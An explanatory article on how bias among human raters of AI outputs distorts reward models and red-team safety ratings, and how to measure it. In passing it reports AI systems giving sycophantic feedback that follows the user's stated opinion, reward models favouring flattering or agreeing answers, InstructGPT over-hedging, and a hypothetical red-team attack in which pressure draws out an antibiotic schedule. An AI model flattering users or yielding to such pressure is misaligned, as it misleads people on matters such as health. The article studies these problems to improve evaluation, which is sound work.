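# How much bias in human raters of AI outputs is acceptable, and how to judge the instructions raters are given

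## What raters do, and what counts as bias in their judgements

Raters, called annotators or labellers in some papers, read an AI system's outputs and record their judgements. Companies that build large language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants, use these judgements to train models and to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Most raters are contractors or crowdworkers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models.

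Bias here means any shift in judgements, in one direction, caused by something that should not count, such as prejudice, the length of an answer or its agreement with the user. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure flu and asks how to take some left over from last year. One answer explains that they will not help, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act on bacteria. The other praises the user for acting early and sets out a five-day schedule. A rater who prefers the second answer has made a mistake, but the mistake could have several causes, which need different remedies.

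### From one choice to a trained model

A preference label records which of two responses a rater judged better. The rater sees the prompt and both responses, and applies the rater instructions, which include all the criteria, examples, warnings and procedures raters are given for judging. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an eight-step scale, which developers still reduce to a choice between the two responses before training. Ouyang and colleagues instead asked raters to rank four to nine responses at a time, because a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. To save money, they collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons.

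A label is also relative. As Lambert points out, the winning response need only beat the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

The developer next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. The logistic function on the right gives the probability that a rater prefers one response, which depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, so a lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

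Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by lowering the average loss, where the loss for each label is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). Suppose the correcting answer scores 1 higher than the agreeing answer. A label for the correcting answer then has a loss of 0.31. A label for the agreeing answer has a loss of 1.31 and pushes the two scores towards each other. If 60 of every 100 labels on pairs like this go to the agreeing answer, the average loss is lowest when that answer leads by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, whatever the raters' reasons for choosing it.

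In the last stage, the developer uses the reward model to train the language model itself. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, none of which had human labels, and added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A lean in the labels therefore affects answers to prompts that no rater saw, and training can enlarge it. Some newer reward models, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) calls generative, write a critique of a response before scoring it.

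### From one attack to a safety decision

A red-team rating is a rater's judgement of whether, or how badly, a model misbehaved when someone tried to make it do so. In Ganguli and colleagues' procedure, an attacker chats with the model, sees two replies at each turn and picks the more harmful one. At the end, the attacker scores the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). In the flu case, an attacker might pose as the sick user, dismiss two warnings and claim that a nurse approved the plan, until the model supplies a schedule for the leftover pills. Three other people then read and scored a sample of 1,000 of the 38,961 transcripts.

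Someone has to turn such scores into a count before anyone can act on them. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to a yes or no, they counted a score of 3 or above as a successful attack. A developer can compare the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed, between two versions of a model or check it against a limit for release. A flu transcript raises this rate if it scores 3 and lowers it if it scores 2.

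The attackers' turn-by-turn choices in the same sessions also trained a harmlessness model, which the researchers used both to build safer assistants and to score the transcripts. Any bias the attackers shared would have affected both the safety training and the scores, so comparing the two could not expose it.

Agreement on what counted as a successful attack was modest. Ganguli and colleagues measured it with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 on the yes-or-no version. For the reviewers alone, it was 0.55. A kappa of this size shows that people disagree, but not why.

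### Four causes behind one split vote

Suppose 100 raters judge the flu pair and 40 choose the agreeing answer. Some of them may have misread a line, hurried, or clicked the wrong side. Such random errors favour no particular kind of response. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats lapses of attention and unclear guidelines as noise, which a programme can reduce by fixing the mistakes or the task. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), disagreement is mostly random when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the interface does not distort those views. Choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad response plausibly meet those conditions.

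Systematic bias shifts many raters' judgements in the same direction. In the flu pair, the agreeing answer is warm and confident, and a rater who knows little medicine may mistake that for quality. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested pairs similar to the flu pair in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. For each of 266 misconceptions, a language model wrote one response that corrected the user and explained why, and another that agreed persuasively. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

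That result is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. The researchers had picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was far more persuasive than ordinary training data. Raters who were just guessing on hard items would also drift towards an even split. The researchers' analysis of existing labels is more direct evidence on whether raters share a bias. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6%.

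A rater who thinks antibiotics work against flu is wrong whatever their values, but if two answers are both medically correct and one is blunt while the other is gentle, raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers then annotated 50 of these cases from each dataset for causes, allowing more than one per case. Verbosity was a factor in 38% and 44% of them, and errors in the response in only 14% and 24%. The sample is small, and the researchers classified the cases themselves with moderate agreement, but the results fit poorly with the idea that dissenting labels are mostly mistakes. Length is hard to classify as a difference of values or a bias, because individuals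 differ in how much detail they like, but raters as a group can still lean towards longer answers.

Instructions can also ask for the wrong thing. If raters are told to pick the response that best does what the user asked, they will favour the dosing schedule, and careful raters will choose it more often than careless ones. Ouyang and colleagues had a version of this problem. Their labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers cared about. They also suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions, partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility.

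Vague instructions cause a different problem, because raters can interpret the same word in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can apply their own interpretation consistently, so repeating the items will not reveal the problem. Disagreement of this kind calls for rewriting the question, whereas genuine differences in values might justify tailoring the model to its users.

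A faulty instruction can also produce near-unanimity. High agreement between raters is therefore no proof that their labels are sound.

### Why a hundred raters do not cancel a shared bias

Suppose the right score for the flu transcript is 3, and each rater gives it either a 2 or a 4, with equal chance. The average of 100 independent raters is close to 3, with a standard error of 0.1, because random errors cancel and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters.

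Suppose the raters also share a bias, and each is one point too lenient because the model was polite and opened with a warning. Individuals now write 1 or 3, and the average of 100 raters is close to 2 instead of 3, again with a standard error of 0.1. With a cut-off of 3, the programme records a failed attack with great confidence. For n independent raters with a shared bias b and random error of standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the average is b² + s²/n, so adding raters reduces the random error but not the bias.

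Majority votes on paired choices can amplify a bias that raters share. Suppose raters choose independently between an answer that rightly corrects the user and one that wrongly agrees. If each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the correction, the majority of 100 raters will almost never choose the agreeing answer. If a shared bias lowers that chance to 45%, a single rater is wrong 55% of the time, the majority of 100 about 82% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 nearly always.

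Real ratings show signs of this one-sidedness. Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters from two sets of human ratings of AI outputs. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent raters' errors had cancelled out, the averages would have stayed about the same. These raters may also hold different views from the rest, so the shift doesn't measure bias alone.

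### Bias needs a target

We can say that a judgement has shifted only if we have a target, meaning what the judgement should have been. For the flu question, the target is the correct answer, and raters who endorse the antibiotics depart from it. For other items, the target is a written policy. A company may decide that its assistant never gives schedules for leftover prescription drugs, and a rater who approves such a schedule departs from the policy even if the schedule is medically sound. Where there is neither a fact nor a policy, as with how gently to correct an anxious person, the target can be the considered judgement of a defined population, such as what adult users of the assistant would conclude if they had time to read and knew the relevant facts.

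A sound judgement can look like bias if there is no standard for what raters should prefer. For example, a response should agree with a user who says that antibiotics do nothing for flu. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in three preference datasets according to whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This limits what can be concluded from the regression by Sharma and colleagues, which did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Sycophancy is agreement with what the user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy, so the rate at which raters prefer agreement does not measure it on its own.

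The lack of a definition to judge against has been a bigger problem in red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective, so nobody can now tell how much of their low kappa came from carelessness and how much from differing ideas of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They also applied eight automated evaluators, which often replace human raters, to identical outputs from two models. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated the newer model more vulnerable and another the older, though the second difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Labels by one of the researchers showed little difference between the models.

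Part of the spread came from evaluator errors, such as flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. Part came from evaluators using different tests. Some checked whether the model had complied with the request, and others checked whether the output could cause harm. A flu transcript in which the model invents a schedule of trivially small doses is a success on the first test and doubtful on the second. Raters can't be called biased for using either test until the instructions specify which one to use.

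If ratings are meant to represent a population, researchers must choose whom to ask and how to combine their answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they trained InstructGPT on the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, under instructions the researchers wrote, and on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that these were the right people to ask. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, which is a concern where groups rate safety differently.

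### The UK AI Security Institute's problem statement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, invites research on several problems, including "systematic human error". Its *Cognitive Science* agenda describes a model trained on people's judgements of its outputs. Those people have idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. The task is to design a process that still yields a model with good outputs. AISI suggests studying whether it helps to weight labels by the rater's confidence, pool several raters' judgements, let raters discuss, or give them more time or AI assistants.

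By the definitions used here, the list mixes individual errors with shared ones. Pooling many people's ratings partly cancels their idiosyncratic priors but does not remove a blind spot they all share. Weighting ratings by confidence helps against a shared bias only if the raters it misleads are less confident, and a persuasive wrong answer may well make them more confident.

The statement explicitly assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters do, and that its outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can discern it at the time. AISI's example of the gap in expertise is computer code. Judges may be unable to tell from reading code whether it will run, but running it would settle the question. The flu answer fits equally well, since a rater may not know the pharmacology but a doctor does. For items like these, it is good to assume a ground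 truth because doing so lets a programme measure raters' errors against a better-informed check.

This assumption fails where there is no such fact to find. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues whose authors include two AISI researchers, describes human values as latent, dependent on context, variable between people and cultures, and changing over time. Calling something a moral blind spot presumes a standard that some of those people would dispute. The assumption is also harder to sustain where an output's quality depends on how it is later used. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful" because the answer required too much speculation about that use. On some items, raters may have no judgement to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a routine greeting, which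 a rater must score despite having no real preference about it.

Most preference labels mix both kinds of question. In the flu case, a single click records a rater's judgement of both the medical claim, which has a knowable answer, and the tone, which has no knowable best answer. If raters judge the two separately, the programme can check their medical judgements against a doctor's and let the users it has chosen to serve judge the tone.

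## Measuring bias in preference labels

When a rater picks the longer of two answers, the label does not record why. The rater may like long answers, or the longer answer may have been better. To measure bias, researchers have to separate the effect of a suspected feature from the quality of the responses, and they usually do this in one of three ways. They can build matched pairs of items that differ only in that feature. They can run a regression on existing labels to estimate how much the feature changes raters' choices when the responses are otherwise alike. Or they can compare raters' labels on gold items with the correct ratings, which a more reliable process has set in advance.

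### Matched pairs and stance reversal

To test whether raters favour confident answers, a researcher can write a confident and a hesitant version of the same flu advice and ask raters to choose between them, shuffling which version appears on the left. If tone should not count, unbiased raters will split evenly, so the bias is the amount by which the confident version's share exceeds 50%. Because the researcher controls the change in tone, this test can show that tone caused the bias with more confidence than an analysis of old labels can.

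It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. A longer version usually says more, and a friendlier version may soften a warning. Agreement with the user is even harder to isolate, because an answer that agrees with a mistaken user makes a different claim from one that corrects them. Raters who choose the correction may be resisting flattery, or they may simply know the subject.

Stance reversal avoids this problem by keeping both answers the same and changing the user's stated view. Suppose answer A says that antibiotics do not help against flu and answer B says that they do. The researcher words both neutrally, without phrases such as "you're right", so that either can follow any message. Half the raters, chosen at random, see the pair below a message from a user who thinks antibiotics are useless against flu. The other half see the same pair below a message from a user who thinks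 they work. The researcher then counts how often raters chose the answer that agreed with the user.

If 70% of raters would choose A on its merits and the user's stance makes no difference, 70% choose A in both halves. Raters then choose the answer that agrees with the user 70% of the time in one half and 30% in the other, which averages 50%. The average is 50% whatever A's share is, so the quality of the answers cancels out, along with their length, tone and everything else that stays the same in both halves.

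Now suppose the stance does influence raters. They choose A 76% of the time when the user favours A and 64% of the time when the user favours B, which leaves B with 36%. The agreeing answer now wins 56% of the time on average, a tilt of 6 points above an even split. Since A is the correct answer, raters are also 12 points less accurate when the user is wrong than when the user is right, which is twice the tilt.

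If a programme collects 2,000 such judgements and 56% of them favour the agreeing answer, the tilt is 6 points, or ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 in log-odds. A reward model would have to score the agreeing answer 0.24 higher to reproduce it. The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 53.8% to 58.2%, or 0.15 to 0.33 in log-odds. This calculation treats the labels as independent, and the true interval is wider if each rater supplies many of them.

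The size of the tilt also depends on which pairs the researcher picks. A shift of 0.24 in log-odds moves an evenly matched pair from 50% to 56%, but moves a pair where 95% of raters would choose the same answer on its merits by only about 1 point. A test built from easy questions can therefore make raters look almost unbiased even if they are noticeably biased on close calls. The test pairs should be about as hard as those in the raters' normal work.

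Stance reversal works only when the user's view should not affect the verdict. If someone asks which of two holidays to book and mentions that they hate beaches, raters should favour the answer that suits them, and a result of 56% would not be a concern. The method also cannot detect a preference for praise, because neutrally worded answers contain none. Measuring that preference requires pairs in which one version of an answer compliments the user and the other does not.

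Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a similar reversal on AI assistants in 2023. They asked the assistants to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions, and added that the user either really liked or really disliked the text. The assistants' feedback followed the user's opinion, although the text was the same. No published study appears to have applied the reversal to human raters. Evidence on how raters respond to agreement comes from regressions and from pairs in which one answer is true and the other false.

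### Regression on existing labels

A programme with thousands of old labels can look for bias in them without a new experiment. For each pair, the analyst notes how the responses differ on a list of features, then fits a model of the raters' choices:

log-odds(A preferred to B) = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the difference between the responses on one feature, and each α is the weight that raters appear to give that feature. Sharma and colleagues set φ to 1 if A had more of the feature, −1 if B did, and 0 if neither did. With this coding, a weight of 0.24 for "matches the user's beliefs" would mean that raters choose the more agreeable response 56% of the time when the two are equal on every other listed feature.

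The last few words of that definition are its weakness. If the list leaves out truthfulness, and true answers agree with users more often than false ones, the weight on agreement will be too high. Sharma and colleagues included truthfulness, along with relevance, logic and quality of writing. They fitted the model to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' comparisons published by Anthropic. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about the same share as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, so the list seems to omit little that a model could learn from those labels.

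Their estimate for agreement is still less reliable than it looks. It combines agreement with what the user stated and agreement with what the user implied, because the researchers could not reliably separate the two effects. When they reran the analysis without part of the data or one of the features, an authoritative manner sometimes predicted choices better than agreement did. The regression can also control for quality only as well as quality was measured, and GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful. Where GPT-4 and the raters both mistook a plausible falsehood for the truth, the analysis counts the raters' mistake as a preference for truth.

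*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions can explain the same preference labels, so a feature that should not count can be indistinguishable from one that should. A larger sample does not solve this, and separating the two takes stronger evidence, such as an intervention or gold labels. Estimates of bias also depend on who did the labelling.

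The validity grades in *From Preference Data to Personalization* offer another way to control for quality, with more recent figures. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered comparisons from people in five countries. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable response in about 59%, 59% and 52% of pairs, respectively.

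Those totals include cases where the user was right and agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena therefore have nearly the same overall gap but differ by 20 points on these invalid claims, where agreement does the most harm.

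The researchers suggest that such differences may come from how each project collected its labels. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to imagine that they had written the request, while Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. A voter who has just described a quarrel with a friend may well want to hear that they were right.

An AI grader made all these judgements of agreement and validity. It matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items, which is good, but its errors could still coincide with the errors being measured. The breakdown also does not control for length or for the correctness of the rest of the answer. It is more useful for finding where in a dataset to look for sycophancy than for measuring the size of the raters' bias.

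### Gold items, and errors behind a confident tone

Gold items have known correct labels, so the programme can count raters' mistakes directly. A high error rate alone does not show bias, because careless raters make mistakes too. To test whether a feature such as confidence misleads raters, the programme can compare their error rates on items where the wrong answer is the more confident one and items where the right answer is. Confidence is probably misleading raters if they err more often on the first group, and probably not if they err equally often on both.

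The misconception test by Sharma and colleagues covered only cases in which the user was wrong, so the agreeing answer was always false. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level included the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the claim that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. Without pairs in which the user was right for comparison, the raters' poorer results at the harder levels could reflect either a preference for agreement or ignorance of the facts. The raters were also not the people who held the misconceptions, so the test mostly measured whether an outsider can recognize a persuasive falsehood.

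The correct answer in a gold pair also needs to be written carefully. The researchers gave the same misconceptions to the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human preferences. The model scored the answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time, but usually scored it below a correction that explained why the user was wrong. On the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing answer still beat the explained correction 45% of the time. These results come from a model rather than from people, but they suggest that a test pairing a brief true answer with a detailed false one will partly measure whether raters prefer answers with explanations.

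The clearest evidence that style misleads raters comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, some with hidden instructions to sound assertive, hesitant, complex or simple, and some with no instruction about style. Crowdworkers marked each of 1,500 outputs for several kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately. The researchers then checked 300 outputs more carefully themselves and used their own ratings as the gold standard.

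| Requested style | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. They found errors in hesitant outputs at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive outputs at less than a tenth of it. Without the researchers' gold ratings, a developer would have concluded that the assertive style made the models more accurate.

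The researchers' exact rates are uncertain. They rated 300 outputs across five styles, or about 60 per style, so a handful of different verdicts would move a rate by several points. They also designed the test, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Their figures exclude refusals, which were far more common in the hesitant style (24%, against 3.5% with no instruction). But neither the small sample nor the exclusion of refusals is likely to explain a gap as wide as 2.2% against 24.6%.

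Measuring agreement between raters would not have revealed the problem. In an earlier experiment in the same study, crowdworkers agreed fairly well on which outputs contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

That experiment also showed that one fault can lower a rater's scores for unrelated qualities. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but it should contain no more factual errors than usual. The crowdworkers marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it guide their answers to the specific questions.

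Overall scores were even less sensitive to errors. In a regression on scores from a separate group of raters, refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller weight. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but the researchers note that it is hard to tell which influences the other, since good answers may also sound more assured. The comparison with gold ratings is stronger evidence because it shows that raters missed errors.

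Gold items are expensive, and they exist only for questions that a better-informed process can settle. Programmes also tend to choose items that experts can settle quickly, and raters may do better on those than on the rest of their work.

### Length

Length is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Earlier studies found that raters favour longer answers up to a point. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human raters with language-model judges across several languages. Both slightly favoured the longer response, humans a little more than the models, and this preference grew with the difference in length, up to a difference of about 100 words.

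More recent work also finds a bias towards length but doesn't settle how strong it is. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) regressed people's ratings on features of the responses, controlling for the prompt, the model and the response's position on the screen. Length had the strongest association with ratings. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, length had a weight of 1.84, against 1.12 for relevance to the prompt and 0.83 for coherence. But the weights estimated from the first turn of each conversation predicted only 54.8% of these later choices, where guessing would get 50%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the bias towards length as consistent but modest, and concludes that length alone cannot separate chosen from rejected responses.

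A preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length counted for more when the prompt was longer, as one would expect if people who ask more want fuller answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly argues that automated judges score longer responses higher partly because they contain more information.

One widely applicable check is to measure what share of the labels a simple rule would reproduce. According to a 2025 estimate whose original source is unclear, "always choose the longer response" reproduces about 57% of labels in Chatbot Arena and in PRISM, a collection of ratings from people in many countries. If the estimate is right, the rule does 7 points better than chance, or 0.28 in log-odds. Raters with no bias at all could produce this gap, so it does not by itself show how biased the raters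 are.

Raters with and without a length bias can choose the longer response equally often. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and raters pick the better response 85% of the time regardless of length. They will choose the longer one in 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 57% of pairs. Now suppose the longer response is better in only half the pairs, and raters choose it 92% of the time when it is better and 22% of the time when it is worse. These raters also choose the longer one in 57% of pairs, but they are biased, because they miss the better response 22% of the time when it is shorter and only 8% of the time when it is longer.

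The rule cannot distinguish these two groups of raters because it does not depend on which response was better. For the same reason, a figure of 50% would not show that raters are unbiased. If the longer response were better in only 40% of pairs, the unbiased raters above would choose it 43% of the time, so a result of 50% would mean that something had biased the raters towards longer responses.

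*JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case of length tracking quality. The researchers deliberately generated outputs of different quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of the pairs that people judged. The human raters picked the better output only 66.9% of the time, so they would have been far more accurate if they had always picked the longer one. In data like these, raters who correctly choose the better output will almost always appear to prefer length.

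The researchers had the weaker outputs rewritten to be longer than the better ones, then asked some of the same raters to judge the pairs again. This let them divide the raters' original 16.9-point margin over chance into a part associated with length and a remainder. They caution that the part associated with length does not measure length bias, because the extra words may contain useful analysis and asking a model to hit a word count can change the quality of its writing.

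To measure its own raters' length bias, a programme therefore needs pairs in which the extra words add no value, or gold ratings for pairs in which the shorter answer is better. A rule's score on ordinary labels is useful mainly as a reason to run one of those tests.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used matched pairs to test people and models on the same five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compared the two rewritten versions so that any traces left by the rewriting would appear in both.

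Three people judged each pair and could call a tie, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the paper's authors judged the pairs for vagueness, which required knowledge of language research. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three commercial language models acting as judges.

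People mostly disliked padding and jargon. They chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, compared with 60.1% for the reward models, and the version with more jargon in 20.9%, compared with 47.5%. Both people and reward models strongly preferred lists, which the reward models chose 89.5% of the time. People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the commercial judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features.

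The researchers also calculated the correlation between how much of a feature a response had and whether it won, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The average across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. On average, responses with more of a feature were slightly less likely to win when people judged them and noticeably more likely to win when the model did.

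This is good evidence that a biased reward model does not by itself prove that raters are equally biased. It is weaker evidence about where the models' bias came from, because the people in the study had not labelled the models' training data. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, which combines several preference datasets. The researchers examined 2,500 Skywork pairs with a recorded chosen and rejected response, and found that the labels themselves leaned somewhat towards lists and jargon. When only one response used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

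The methods gave opposite results for jargon. The existing labels suggest that raters slightly prefer it, but in the matched pairs people rejected it four times out of five. This may be partly because different people made the two sets of labels. Technical terms may also tend to come with expertise in ordinary responses, and people may be rewarding the expertise. The researchers suggest that features stand out more when a rewrite isolates them.

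Some of the human results are too noisy to support much. After the researchers set aside ties and three-way splits, 85 flattery pairs remained, which gives an interval of about 11 points either way around 50%, wide enough to include a tilt of 6 points. The raters also barely agreed with one another. The researchers scored agreement as 100% for a unanimous verdict and 67% for a two-to-one verdict, so three people choosing between two responses at random would average 75%. Agreement averaged 74% on the flattery pairs and 72% on the length pairs. The roughly even split on flattery may therefore mean that raters were indifferent to it, or that some liked it and others were put off.

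Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. Human raters are inconsistent, while a reward model gives the same score every time, so noise may explain part of the difference in size between −0.12 and +0.36. The difference in sign is harder to explain this way, although averaging over five features hides that people liked lists and disliked padding.

The pairs were not perfectly matched either. In the paper's example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions the hormone cortisol, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". A rater who rejects the long answer may object to the jargon more than the length.

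A developer whose reward model favours padding should therefore test the raters directly before rewriting their instructions. If the raters already choose the shorter version two times out of three, a warning against long answers would correct little and may make them favour short answers too much.

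## Measuring bias in red-team and safety ratings

Unbiased raters should split evenly between two equally good answers, so bias in preference labels shows up as a departure from 50%. Red-team ratings have no such midpoint. A rater judges whether the model misbehaved in one transcript, and the correct share of "yes" verdicts may be 30% or 0.3%, depending on the model and its attackers.

Raters usually label fewer transcripts harmful than safe, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of their work. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a rater who calls everything safe is right 99% of the time but catches no harm. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A developer may release a dangerous model if raters miss a harm, whereas a false alarm means that someone has to review a harmless transcript again or that the model learns to refuse requests it should answer.

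Raters also differ in strictness. Two raters may interpret the flu transcript the same way, yet one scores it 2, which counts as a failed attack, and the other scores it 3, which counts as a success.

### Misses and false alarms

The miss rate is the share of harmful transcripts that raters call safe. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that raters call harmful. Measuring either rate requires gold items, which are transcripts with trusted labels to compare against the raters' answers.

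Suppose a programme has gold ratings for 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and tries two sets of rater instructions on them. Raters given instructions A miss 20% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Raters given instructions B miss 30% and wrongly flag 1%.

| | Instructions A | Instructions B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms caught, of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Harms missed | 20 | 30 |
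| False alarms, of 900 harmless transcripts | 45 | 9 |
| Reported rate of harm | 12.5% | 7.9% |

B's raters miss ten more harms than A's, but B looks better on the usual summaries. Its reported rate is 2.1 points from the true 10%, compared with 2.5 points for A, and its raters make 39 mistakes, compared with 65. A reported rate can be close to the truth just because misses and false alarms cancel. For example, raters who missed 45 of the 100 harms and wrongly flagged 45 harmless transcripts would report exactly 10%.

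Switching from A to B avoids 36 false alarms but adds ten misses, so A is better if a miss is more than 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which is probably true for most safety decisions.

The error in the reported rate also depends on the share of transcripts that are harmful. If only 20 of the 1,000 transcripts were harmful and the raters' error rates stayed the same, raters under A would catch 16 harms and raise 49 false alarms, so they would report a rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Raters under B would report about 2.4%. A developer whose model had become much safer would therefore see less of the improvement under A.

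Part of the difference between A and B may come from how strong an impression of harm raters need before they flag a transcript. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, assumes that each transcript gives the rater an impression of harm and that the rater flags it when the impression passes a personal cut-off. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the impressions from harmful and harmless transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width, the curves are 2.5 standard deviations apart under A and 2.9 under B. Raters under B would then be slightly better at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, but would use a higher cut-off. If they lowered it until they missed only 20% of harmful transcripts, they would wrongly flag about 2% of harmless ones, and both error rates would be lower than under A. A lower cut-off might therefore fix B's extra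 misses. With a five-point scale, the programme can test this without new ratings by counting a score of 2 as a successful attack.

Miss rates are hard to measure because harm is rare. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, experts would have to read about 10,000 random ones to find 100 harmful ones. A test set with extra harmful transcripts reduces the reading, although raters may become more alert when harm is common. Even with 100 harmful transcripts for each set of instructions, the comparison can be inconclusive. If raters miss 20% under instructions A and 30% under instructions B, on separate transcripts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so B might be no worse than A. Experts also have to check transcripts that raters called safe, because auditing only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses.

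### Agreement between raters

Programmes without gold items often report how far raters agree. Raw agreement is misleading when harm is rare: two raters who each flag 5% of transcripts at random agree on 90.5% of them. A chance-corrected coefficient such as kappa allows for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

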